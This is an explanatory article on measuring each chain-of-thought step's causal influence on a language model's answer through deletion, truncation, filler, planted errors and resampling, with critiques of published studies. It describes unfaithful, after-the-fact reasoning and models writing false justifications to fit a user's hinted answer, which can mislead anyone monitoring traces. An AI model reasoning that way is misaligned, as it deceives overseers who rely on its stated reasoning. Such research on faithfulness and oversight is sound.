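# Measuring how much each reasoning step influences a language model's answer by altering the step

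## What does it mean to say that a reasoning step influenced the answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before answering a problem. The trace consists of steps, each usually a sentence or a line of calculation. The answer may not depend on these steps, even though they look much like the working a pupil shows in an exam. Researchers test whether a single step influenced the answer by altering the step, making the model answer again, and measuring how much the answer, or its probability, changes.

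Developers could use the result to find the step that led a model to a wrong answer, and anyone who pays for long traces could use it to drop the steps that make no difference. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step by its effect on the answer, and found that a model kept most of its accuracy on mathematics problems without the lowest-scoring half of its steps. When they trained a smaller model on traces pruned in this way, its average trace shrank from 732 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 488, with no loss of accuracy. They report a 66% reduction in their abstract, but the drop from 732 to 488 is one third. The stakes are higher in safety, where some researchers propose to monitor models by reading their traces for signs of unsafe behaviour. Zhao and colleagues point out that a step with no effect on the answer may mislead someone reading the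 trace about the model's computation.

A shop has three boxes of 12 pens, 6 of the pens are broken, and someone asks a model how many work. The model writes "3×12=36", then "36−6=30", and answers 30. Did the line "3×12=36" influence that answer?

### How a model produces its text

At each position in a text, a language model takes in everything written so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function by the name of softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, a conversion that Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models* walks through in code:

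probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose the model is about to answer and only three candidates matter: "30" with a logit of 9, "32" with 6 and "36" with 4. Their probabilities are about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. These depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave them unchanged. A candidate whose logit is 3 higher than another's is always about 20 times as likely.

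The model draws one token from this distribution (or takes the most likely one), adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes each token's probability as P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the chance of that token given all the tokens before it. Teaching material from Stanford University explains that these earlier tokens include both the prompt and the tokens the model has already generated. Once the model has written "36", it is input for everything that comes later, just as the question is. An earlier step can therefore influence a later one. The experiment is possible for the same reason, because a researcher can replace "36" with "38" and the model will compute its next token from the altered text.

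The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead, as Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) do in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* when they score a whole step. To get an answer partway through a trace, researchers use a forced answer, which means they stop the trace at a chosen point and append a cue, such as Zhao and colleagues' "The final result is". They usually measure changes against the reference answer, which the model gives after its full, unaltered trace. Using probabilities lets a researcher detect that the reference answer's probability has fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, even though it remains the model's first choice.

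### The paths from question to answer

A causal diagram shows each item as a point, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. The obvious diagram for the pens is a chain in which the question leads to the first line, the first line to the second, and the second to the answer. Items that lie between a cause and its effect, as the two lines do here, are called mediators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) also applies this term to parts of neural networks.

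The chain leaves out some arrows. The question stays in the model's input to the end, so it has a direct arrow to the answer, and a model that can work out 30 internally does not need the written lines. The first line also has an arrow that skips the second line and goes straight to the answer. With two steps there are six possible arrows in all, and with a hundred steps there are more than five thousand. The architecture permits all of these influences, but we need experiments to measure how strong each one is.

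Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran a coarse version of that experiment, treating the whole trace as one item. They tested whether the answer depends on the trace and whether it depends on the instruction (the task description and wording around a fixed question). If only the trace matters, the structure is a causal chain. If only the instruction matters, the trace and answer share a common cause and may agree without either depending on the other. If both matter, they call the structure a full connection. They set aside the case in which neither matters.

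On school word problems, replacing the numbers in GPT-3.5-turbo's traces with random digits cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction made no real difference. This is a causal chain, in which the instruction affects the answer only through the trace. On addition of long numbers, corrupting the trace lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the wrong suggestion lowered it to 22.8%. The model dates from 2023, so these figures shouldn't be taken to describe current systems. Bao and colleagues also inferred that a causal link was missing when its effect was statistically insignificant, which is weaker than showing that the link is absent. Still, the model wrote out neat working for both kinds of arithmetic but depended on it only for the word problems, and someone reading the traces would have had little way to tell.

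### Intervening and observing

Collecting thousands of unaltered traces and checking whether good reasoning goes with good answers cannot show whether the reasoning influenced the answers. The two usually do go together, but an easy question makes both a correct first line and a correct answer likely, whether or not the model uses the line. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) illustrates this difference between association and cause with symptoms and diseases. However much data we have on how they occur together, we cannot tell from the data alone whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

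What settles it is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(x). In his framework a set of equations describes how each variable gets its value from others. The operation do(x) deletes the equation for one variable, puts a constant in its place, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the pens problem the first line normally gets its content from the question and from the luck of the draw among tokens. Setting it to "3×12=38" cuts it loose from both, while every later token still comes about in the usual way. The effect of the line on the answer 30 is then a difference between two probabilities:

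P(30 | do(first line = "3×12=36")) − P(30 | do(first line = "3×12=38"))

When the question is fixed, only the random draws vary, and they are independent of one another. Waiting for the model to write "38" by itself would therefore give the same probabilities as typing it in, but could take an extremely long time. A researcher can also run the same model from the same text as often as the budget allows, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

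The researcher then cuts the trace after the altered first line and has the model continue. If the model writes "38−6=32" and answers 32, that is good evidence that the altered number affected the answer through the text. If the model answers 30, the altered number did not change the answer. Perhaps the model worked directly from the question, or perhaps it recomputed 3×12 and corrected the line, and the researcher cannot tell which from the answer alone. An answer of 31 would be harder to interpret, because the edit would have changed the answer, but not to the one that follows from the edited line.

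The pens edit is informative because exactly one new answer follows from it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used edits with this property to test twelve models. Each model filled in an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist or a record of the variables in a short program, from which a fixed rule yields the final result. The researchers checked whether the model's result followed from its own structure, then edited the structure and checked whether the new result followed from the edited version. On the program-tracing task, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent with its own record 74% of the time, but consistent both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. Across the models, the average gap between these two rates was around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

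Agreement between the working and the answer was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer relied on the working. But the authors switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so the numbers do not apply directly to long free-form traces. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the models had difficulty applying the rule, since most of the fragility disappeared once they could hand that last derivation to an external tool.

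### Total and direct effects

The experiment with the pens didn't specify what happens to the second line after the edit. The researcher can let the model rewrite that line or leave it unchanged, and the two choices measure different quantities. In an invented example, the unaltered trace gives 30 with probability 0.98. The researcher changes 36 to 38, deletes everything after it, and samples a hundred new continuations, or rollouts. In 70 of them the model writes "38−6=32" and answers 32. In the other 30 it goes back to 36 and answers 30. The probability of 30 has dropped by 0.68, which is the total effect of the edit, including its effect through later lines. The researcher then makes the same edit but keeps "36−6=30" and forces an answer immediately. The model now gives 30 with probability 0.96, so the direct effect, which excludes any change in the later lines, is 0.02.

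Both numbers are correct. The first line strongly affected what the model wrote next, but it had little further effect once the second line was there. The total effect is useful for finding where an error began, and the direct effect for finding which lines the model draws on when it answers. Wei and colleagues make a related distinction between studies that resample the trace, and so describe a distribution over possible continuations, and their own "local" approach, which keeps one given trace and measures how its parts affect one another. Local measurement takes much less compute because the model only has to score existing text.

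A total effect can also hide two influences that work in opposite directions. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gives a classic medical example. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages clots. A study of the total effect could therefore find little, even though the pill directly affects the blood. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a draft about AI agents, works out the same problem for a chain of four steps with known links. In about one run in ten, the decisive step has a total effect of exactly zero because its direct path and its path through a later step cancel, although its direct effect in those runs is 0.25. This is a toy chain with weights that Mahale chose as the worst case, but it shows that a step with zero total effect can still have an influence.

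One difficulty with the direct effect is that it depends on what the researcher holds the later steps at. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug appears to do nothing if the aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but it works if the aspirin is held at a full dose. Pearl calls the first quantity the natural direct effect and the second the controlled direct effect. In the pens example, keeping "36−6=30" in place corresponds to the natural version. If the researcher replaced that line with "Now take away the broken pens" and kept it there, only the first line would contain a total, and changing 36 to 38 might well change the answer. Another difficulty is that holding later steps fixed can produce an odd trace, such as "3×12=38" followed by "36−6=30". Mahale reports how often the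 system would have produced such a continuation by itself, which in the toy chain is one time in ten after a change to the decisive step.

The same split applies to the trace as a whole, with the question as the cause and the trace as the mediator. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) took questions such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan and wrote a variant of each, in this case replacing Vulcan with Neptune. They measured the direct path by giving the model the new question with the old trace, and the path through the text by giving it the old question with the new trace. On school word problems, swapping the trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while swapping the question lowered it by 1. For GPT-4, the drops were 21 and 30 points. Both models are old by now, but GPT-4's result shows that a question can have a sizeable influence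 on the answer through both paths at once.

### Influence and faithfulness

Much of the literature on these experiments is about faithfulness, which Wei and colleagues describe as how well the written trace represents the model's underlying thought process. Influence is narrower and concerns only how the text affects the answer. A trace can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model can multiply 3 by 12 without writing anything down, but writes "3 × 12 = 36" anyway. Its trace may describe the calculation quite accurately. If a researcher changes 36 to 38, the answer stays at 30 because the model has redone the sum from the question. Most people would want it to do this, since repeating planted mistakes would make the model easier to measure but no better at arithmetic. When the answer does not depend on the trace, Bao and colleagues favour a less charitable interpretation, that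 the model may be explaining an answer it already has. The results of the early editing experiments, which began in 2023, were ambiguous in the same way. Distinguishing between the two interpretations requires evidence from inside the model, such as the studies cited in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), in which researchers copied internal values from one run to another.

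The opposite case is more troubling for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Wei and colleagues cite research in which incorrect hints led models to construct elaborate but false justifications. Suppose the user added a note to the pens question, "I think it's 28", and the model wrote "3×12=36", then "36−6=30, and two more are probably faulty, so 28". If a researcher changed the 28 in that line to 27, the answer might well become 27, so the line has influence by any of the measures above. But the model added the two faulty pens because of the note, which does not appear in the trace. To reveal the note's influence, the researcher would have to alter the prompt, because editing the lines one at a time would not show it.

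## How is a step altered, and what did the first tests find?

Researchers follow much the same procedure whether they delete a step, reword it or plant an error in it:

1. Ask the model the question, let it write a full trace, and record its reference answer.
2. Split the trace into steps.
3. Choose one step.
4. Edit it.
5. Keep the later steps, cut them off, or have the model write them again.
6. Ask for the answer, and record either the answer itself or the probability of the reference answer.
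7. Compare the result with what the model does when the step is intact, then go back to line 3 for the next step.

Researchers also have to choose how to split a trace into steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a standard tool to split traces into sentences, which gave four steps per trace on average. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split traces at line breaks, transition words and sentence ends. Its splitter scored 0.87 against human annotation, where 1 means the splitter found every boundary and added none. If a splitter put both of the pens calculations into one step, deleting that step would remove the whole trace, and we would learn nothing about the first calculation by itself.

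### Kinds of edit

Suppose the full first line of the pens trace is "The boxes hold 3×12=36 pens". The edits in the table all change this line, but each removes something different.

| Edit | What the line becomes | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The line's information and its tokens | All other lines |
| Truncation | Nothing, and the trace ends there | The line and everything after it | The lines before it |
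| Filler | "... ... ... ..." | The information | The number of tokens |
| Numerical offset | "The boxes hold 3×12=38 pens" | The correct value | Wording, topic and length |
| Swapped entity | "The boxes hold 3×12=36 pencils" | The object that the number describes | The value and the form of the sentence |
| Contradiction | "The boxes do not hold 36 pens" | The claim | The topic, and the number 36 |
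| Paraphrase | "With 12 pens in each of 3 boxes, there are 36" | The original wording | The meaning |

A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so deleting a step removes both calculation and information. If the answer changes, either loss could be the reason. Replacing the step with filler text of the same length removes only the information, which separates the two effects.

The numerical offset is the easiest edit to interpret because it leads to one definite new answer. A contradiction is harder to interpret, though it seems more drastic. "The boxes do not hold 36 pens" doesn't imply any particular number of working pens, and it leaves the number 36 there for the model to use. Swapping pens for pencils doesn't affect the arithmetic, but a similar swap in a question about who inherited a house could decide the answer. A researcher therefore has to know whether a detail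 matters to the question before drawing conclusions from an unchanged answer. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so it can serve as a control for how much answers vary when nothing important has changed.

It also matters who writes the edit. A simple rule, such as adding 2 to a number, always produces an error, but contradictions and subtler mistakes usually come from another language model, which may fail to make the intended mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes an edit in which another model writes a sensible next step in the first person, so the step can be correct even though its author has changed. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an arithmetic error, such as 3+4=6, at the start of the model's reasoning, using the same error for every model on a given question. This makes the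 models easy to compare, but it measures how they handle a planted error, not how much any of their own steps contributed. Text that a model would not have written itself raises further problems, so some researchers sample replacement steps from the model instead.

### What happens to the later steps

How researchers handle the later steps can matter as much as the edit. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) separates the two. In one condition, the researchers removed a faulty passage from a model's reasoning about a translation and kept the rest of the trace. In another, they removed the same passage and had the model rewrite everything after it.

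Keeping the later steps gives the direct effect of the edit. In the pens example this was only 0.02, because the model could copy the answer from the kept line "36−6=30". Someone who ran only this version would conclude that the first line hardly mattered, although the 36 in the second line came from it. The researcher could also change the second line to "38−6=32" to match the edit. But then two lines are altered and the second states the new answer, so a switch to 32 would be weak evidence of the first line's influence.

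Cutting the later steps and forcing an answer removes the copy. Suppose the model answers 30 with probability 0.90 right after "3×12=36" and 0.40 right after "3×12=38". The difference, 0.50, is a controlled direct effect in Pearl's sense, with the later steps fixed as empty. But the model then has to do the rest of the problem without writing anything. In a long problem it may fail with either version of the line, and the line will then seem to have no effect even if the full solution depends on it.

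Researchers can also truncate the trace without altering any step. Comparing the answer after a cut with the answer after the full trace shows the joint effect of all the steps after the cut. To measure one step, they compare the answer when the trace is cut just before it with the answer when the trace is cut just after it. If the probability of the answer 30 is 0.60 with no trace, 0.90 after the first step and 0.98 after the second, then the first step adds 0.30 and the second adds 0.08. A step that repeats an earlier one adds nothing by this measure, even if the model could have used either.

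The total effect is measured by having the model write the later steps again. It was 0.68 when the model corrected the altered line in 30 of 100 continuations. If a stronger model corrected the line in 97, the total effect would be 0.01, about the same as if the line had no influence. The rewritten steps can help distinguish these cases. If the model writes "Wait, 3×12 is 36", the altered line clearly affected the trace, but the correction kept that effect from reaching the answer.

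Rewriting also introduces chance, because two continuations of the same unaltered line can end in different answers. Mahale shows how this can mislead, using the same toy chain as before, in which two of the four steps have no influence on the outcome. If the researcher redraws one of these idle steps and uses new random draws for every later step, the influential step that follows is redrawn too, so the idle step gets exactly the same score as the influential one. If the later steps reuse their original random draws, both idle steps score exactly zero. A researcher who cannot control the random draws can sample many continuations of the edited line and as many of the original, and compare the averages.

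Sampling continuations takes much more compute than forcing answers. For a trace of 100 steps, truncation needs about 100 forced answers, while sampling 100 continuations after each edit requires 10,000 partial traces, not counting any generated for comparison.

### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, ran four tests using truncation, planted mistakes, filler and paraphrase. Their main model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Anthropic had trained it as a helpful assistant. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam (LogiQA). For each question they sampled 100 traces, asked for "the single, most likely answer", and recorded the model's probability for each answer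 letter. The traces were short by current standards, with 89% between three and six sentences long.

In the first test, the researchers truncated each trace at every sentence boundary, starting with no sentences, and checked how often the answer matched the answer given after the full trace. They plotted the share of matching answers against the fraction of the trace that remained. The area over this curve is 0 if the answer never changes and is larger when the answer depends on more of the trace.

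For the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest of the trace again from that point. The authors judged that the rewritten sentence contained a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have been weaker than intended. They summarised the results with the same kind of area.

| Task | Area, truncation | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
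|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA. The two tests rank the tasks almost identically, which is reassuring because one removes text and the other corrupts it. Greater influence on answers did not mean larger gains in accuracy. The traces for LogiQA raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but LogiQA answers depended on the trace more than answers to any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most sensible ending to a text, the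 traces changed some answers and lowered accuracy.

Multiple-choice options can complicate the result. In one example from the paper, 30% of an invented people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of everyone owns at least four. Its original answer was 7.2%. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues present this as the model picking the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded no effect even though the model had followed the mistake.

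The third test replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest trace for that question. If a trace helped only because extra tokens allow extra computation, the dots should have helped too. They did not improve accuracy, and longer rows slightly reduced it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had seen little such text in training. The test covered only one model, which had not been trained to use filler.

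In the fourth test, a language model paraphrased the opening sentences of a trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. The researchers did not paraphrase whole traces because the last sentences nearly always state the answer. Accuracy stayed close to its usual level on almost all tasks, so the benefit of the traces probably did not depend on information hidden in their exact wording.

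Anthropic's post *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* treats an unchanged answer after truncation, a mistake or filler as a possible sign of unfaithful reasoning. After a paraphrase, a changed answer is the possible sign. The team called these only signs because reasoning written after the fact can still be accurate.

### Model size and accuracy without a trace

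Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they compared each model's answer after a full trace with its answer after none, instead of altering individual steps. They had found that this comparison predicted well how the tasks ranked in the truncation and mistake tests. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model. On six, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models changed their answers less often, and models of a given size changed theirs less often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

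A model that can already answer a question without a trace has little room to change its answer, which weakens this conclusion. On ARC Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model was right about 96% of the time both with and without a trace. Two sets of answers that are each 96% correct must agree on at least 92% of the questions, so the trace could change at most about 8% of the answers, however the model used it. On AQuA, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with a trace, so the trace had to change at least 15% of the answers. The accuracies alone therefore show that the trace changed more answers on AQuA than on ARC Easy. Larger models do better without a trace, so they would appear to rely on their traces less even if size had no effect on how they use the text.

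Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of openly available models to examine this problem. They found a similar pattern in some of them. In the Pythia family, the share of unchanged answers first fell with size and then rose, but the smallest models tended to pick particular answer letters whatever the question was. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with or without a trace, so its score does not measure whether it uses the reasoning.

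To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often a model without a trace picked the same letter again. They divided the share of unchanged answers by this rate, and the small models' high scores largely disappeared. Across models and tasks, the corrected score was closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, meaning that a linear fit on accuracy accounts for 74% of the variation in the score. They took this as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness.

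The correction itself produces some of that relationship. A model that answers every four-option question correctly with or without a trace never changes its answers, so its uncorrected score is 1. When the options are shuffled, the right answer keeps the same letter about one time in four, so the model's corrected score is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. A model that always picks A gets a corrected score of 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The correction thus raises the scores of accurate models, and the R² for the uncorrected score was only 0.025. But the basic objection doesn't depend on this statistic, since the limit on ARC Easy follows from the accuracy figures.

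One author accepted much of the objection in public discussion of the original study. The author thought the results showed less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, but did not clearly show that faithfulness falls with size. When a question has one right answer, a test that detects reliance only when the model makes a mistake will work poorly on any model that makes few mistakes. A possible remedy from the discussion is to compare models of different sizes at the same level of performance. The study can also be partly defended, because even its largest model depended on its trace for sufficiently hard sums, and people will presumably keep giving stronger models harder problems.

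Another response is to make the trace harder to bypass. In a companion study, which the Anthropic post also summarises, researchers had models break a question into smaller ones and answer each separately. Truncating or corrupting this reasoning changed the final answers more often than doing the same to ordinary traces. In the most separated version, a model works on each part without being given the full question, which makes it harder to go directly from the question to the answer.

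Newer measures have the same difficulty. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked several automatic measures against traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Each measure was scored on how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Using only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric. Only a language model asked to judge the traces did better, at 0.782. On questions that the models got wrong, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful traces, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance. The labels are human judgements about a process that nobody observed, so they don't settle which traces were really faithful. Accuracy also caused trouble in the opposite direction from the size comparison, where the accurate models looked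 unfaithful, because here unfaithful traces went with wrong answers.

### Small changes to intermediate numbers

Also in 2023, Gao tried an edit closer to the pens example. He took school word problems that a model had solved correctly, picked a number at random from each trace, and changed it by up to 3 in either direction. The model then rewrote the rest of the trace. If it had used the altered numbers, nearly all of its answers should have been wrong.

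GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 63% for a version of GPT-4 without the assistant training and 33% for the older GPT-3.5. Each setting had about 100 problems, so the GPT-4 figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is larger than that.

Gao also examined separately the problems that GPT-4 solved with a trace but got wrong when it had to answer immediately. After the edit, it still got 65% of them right. This bears on the objection about accuracy, because on these problems the model did not have the answer before it started writing. It presumably recovered by working out the correct value again in the new lines. If so, the altered number had little effect on the answer, even though the model still needed the trace as a whole to reach it.

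Some of the altered numbers were probably copies from the question. If "3×12" becomes "4×12", a model can restore the 3 by looking back at the question, which takes no arithmetic. Changing the result, 36, is a better test of whether the model depends on a calculation it has written down. Averaging over both sorts of number, as Gao did, makes it hard to say how often a model would carry a false result forward. (Gao also used Shapley values, a way of sharing out credit, to estimate how much each number contributed.)

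*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) says that in both Gao's experiment and the Anthropic tests, models often reached the same conclusion after the edits had broken the logic. This is a fair summary of Gao's results. In the Anthropic tests, it fits the science questions much better than the algebra problems, where most answers changed.

### Contradicting the first step

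Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, used a much blunter edit. A language model wrote a statement that contradicted the first step of a trace, and an agent based on GPT-4o then rewrote all the later steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from another company, rated how similar the new answer was to the original, from 0 to 1. Khanzadeh subtracted this rating from 1 to get a faithfulness score, and counted a violation whenever a strong enough contradiction left the answer nearly the same.

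The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. This difference between known facts and calculation agrees with the Anthropic results. In one case, the edit made the agent start from the claim that humans do not cause global warming, but its final answer still had a similarity of 0.97 to the original.

Khanzadeh considers this proof that the reasoning was a justification after the fact. But the paper also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual view. Since the agent wrote those later steps itself, the written correction may have led it back to the original answer. As with planted arithmetic mistakes, a low score here could reflect good error correction. Forcing an answer immediately after the contradiction would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

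Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but reports an audit of 30 traces, with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The rates for the three subjects cannot all come from 30 traces with one verdict each, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of 35. Khanzadeh also reports no runs in which the first step stayed the same and the agent wrote the rest again, so for mathematics, where most answers changed, we can't tell how many would have changed without the alteration.

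### Does the answer settle before the trace ends?

Researchers still use truncation to check whether a trace is "performative", meaning that the model fixed its answer early and the remaining text made no difference. In a recent example, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cut traces at every tenth of their length and measured the probability of the answer that had followed the full trace. For nearly all the models and training runs, this probability rose on average as more of the trace was kept. The exception was one version of Google's Gemma. The researchers concluded that the models were using their traces. The rise is good evidence against answers that were completely fixed from the start, but it would also appear if a trace stated its answer near the end and the model merely copied it.

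Li and colleagues studied the same question from inside the model using the logit lens, a technique that converts the internal values at each layer into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer when that answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the written trace had stated the answer yet. Over nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, where the text continues but the internal probability hardly changes. The method tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as uncommitted.

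A steady probability does not show that the text is useless, so Li and colleagues altered the traces to test whether it is. First they cut traces at a confabulated step and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step of the same trace, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The comparison with random cuts favors the confabulated step, because the researchers had chosen the one at which the correct answer was most probable. We would expect a forced answer to do well there even if every earlier step had been essential.

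The results also varied by task. Cutting at the confabulated step gained 8.0 points over a nearby cut on logical deduction puzzles, but made no detectable difference on competition mathematics or graduate-level science. The authors suggest that on harder problems the model is still working out the answer at these steps, so a cut removes useful calculation. This reading is sensible, and it means the headline figure of 58.0% should not be taken as the share of text a model could do without.

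In their other test, Li and colleagues replaced the confabulated step with text of the same length from a different problem and kept the rest of the trace. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. They infer that the model had not used the confabulated text when it first produced its answer.

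The pens example suggests a more cautious interpretation. Their test keeps all the later steps, which the model wrote after reading the original text. Those steps may already contain whatever the replaced step contributed, just as "36−6=30" contains the result of the first line. This would also explain why replacing even a random step with text from an unrelated problem lowered the score by only 2 points. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the steps depend closely on one another, replacing a confabulated step lowered the score by 8.8 points. The experiment is decent evidence that these steps usually have little direct effect on the answer. To find out whether they had shaped the rest of the trace, the researchers would have had to let the model write the later steps again.

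## What does resampling a step show that editing it does not?

In their last test, Li and colleagues replaced a step with text from a different problem, which the model would almost never have written at that point. Most of the edits described so far share this problem to some degree. A model that has just read about three boxes of 12 pens will nearly always write "3×12=36" and hardly ever "3×12=38". Researchers call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. After an off-policy edit, the model is continuing from text it rarely produces, so its response may be poor evidence of what the original step did. Researchers can instead have the model write the replacement itself many times and compare the answers that follow.

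### Why an edit may have no effect

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* measured how often models recover from edits to their own traces. The researchers took 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine models had solved, cut each trace at one of five points, and inserted one of seven edits. These included a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the edited trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct. In most settings the models recovered almost every time, though less reliably when the edit came early. Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Some edits lengthened the trace by more than 200%.

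Editing a step can also change its style, and in current reasoning models a change of style can apparently affect the answer by itself. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of the step's meaning. When another model paraphrased the trace up to the cut, keeping its content, the tested models expressed less doubt afterwards and solved fewer problems. Paraphrasing had made little difference in Anthropic's 2023 tests, which used much shorter traces.

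*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that models ignore an edit because they recognise that someone has tampered with their reasoning. The researchers altered half of the traces they gave to four open models, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked whether each trace had been altered. Accuracy was generally modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the whole second half of a trace was missing. Without the warning, it was no better than guessing. When told that a step had changed and asked which one, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent.

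A model's report on its own trace is imperfect evidence of what it detects internally. Still, a model can evidently disregard an edit without being able to identify it as one. The question and the earlier lines remain in its input, and they may make it more likely to return to the previous line of thought than to continue from the odd sentence.

### Resampling one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, replaced edits with resampling. To score one sentence of a trace, they proceeded as follows:

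1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, sample 100 rollouts, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 more rollouts, in which the model writes a new sentence in its place and then everything after it.
3. From the second group, discard the rollouts whose new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions of final answers are.

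Rollouts that start just after one sentence also start just before the next, so the same 100 rollouts can serve as those that keep the first sentence and those that leave out the second. Because the model rewrites all the later steps, this method measures a step's total effect, as defined earlier. Others had already resampled from individual tokens. In a post about their work, Bogdan and Macar point out that a trace has 10 to 30 times as many tokens as sentences, and that sentences, unlike tokens, can be sorted into categories such as plans and calculations.

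For the last step they used the KL divergence. If P is the distribution of answers without the sentence and Q the distribution with it, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers of P(answer) × log(P(answer) ÷ Q(answer))

Suppose the model answers 30 in 90% of rollouts and 32 in 10% with the first line of the pens trace, and 30 in 60% and 32 in 40% without it. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the shares were the same with and without the line.

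The KL divergence detects any change in the distribution of answers, including a shift from one wrong answer to another, but it doesn't show whether the change helped. A sentence that makes the right answer more likely and one that makes it less likely both get positive scores. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the probability of the original final answer after the step minus its probability before the step. The choice of measure can also change which steps rank highest.

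### The filter for meaning

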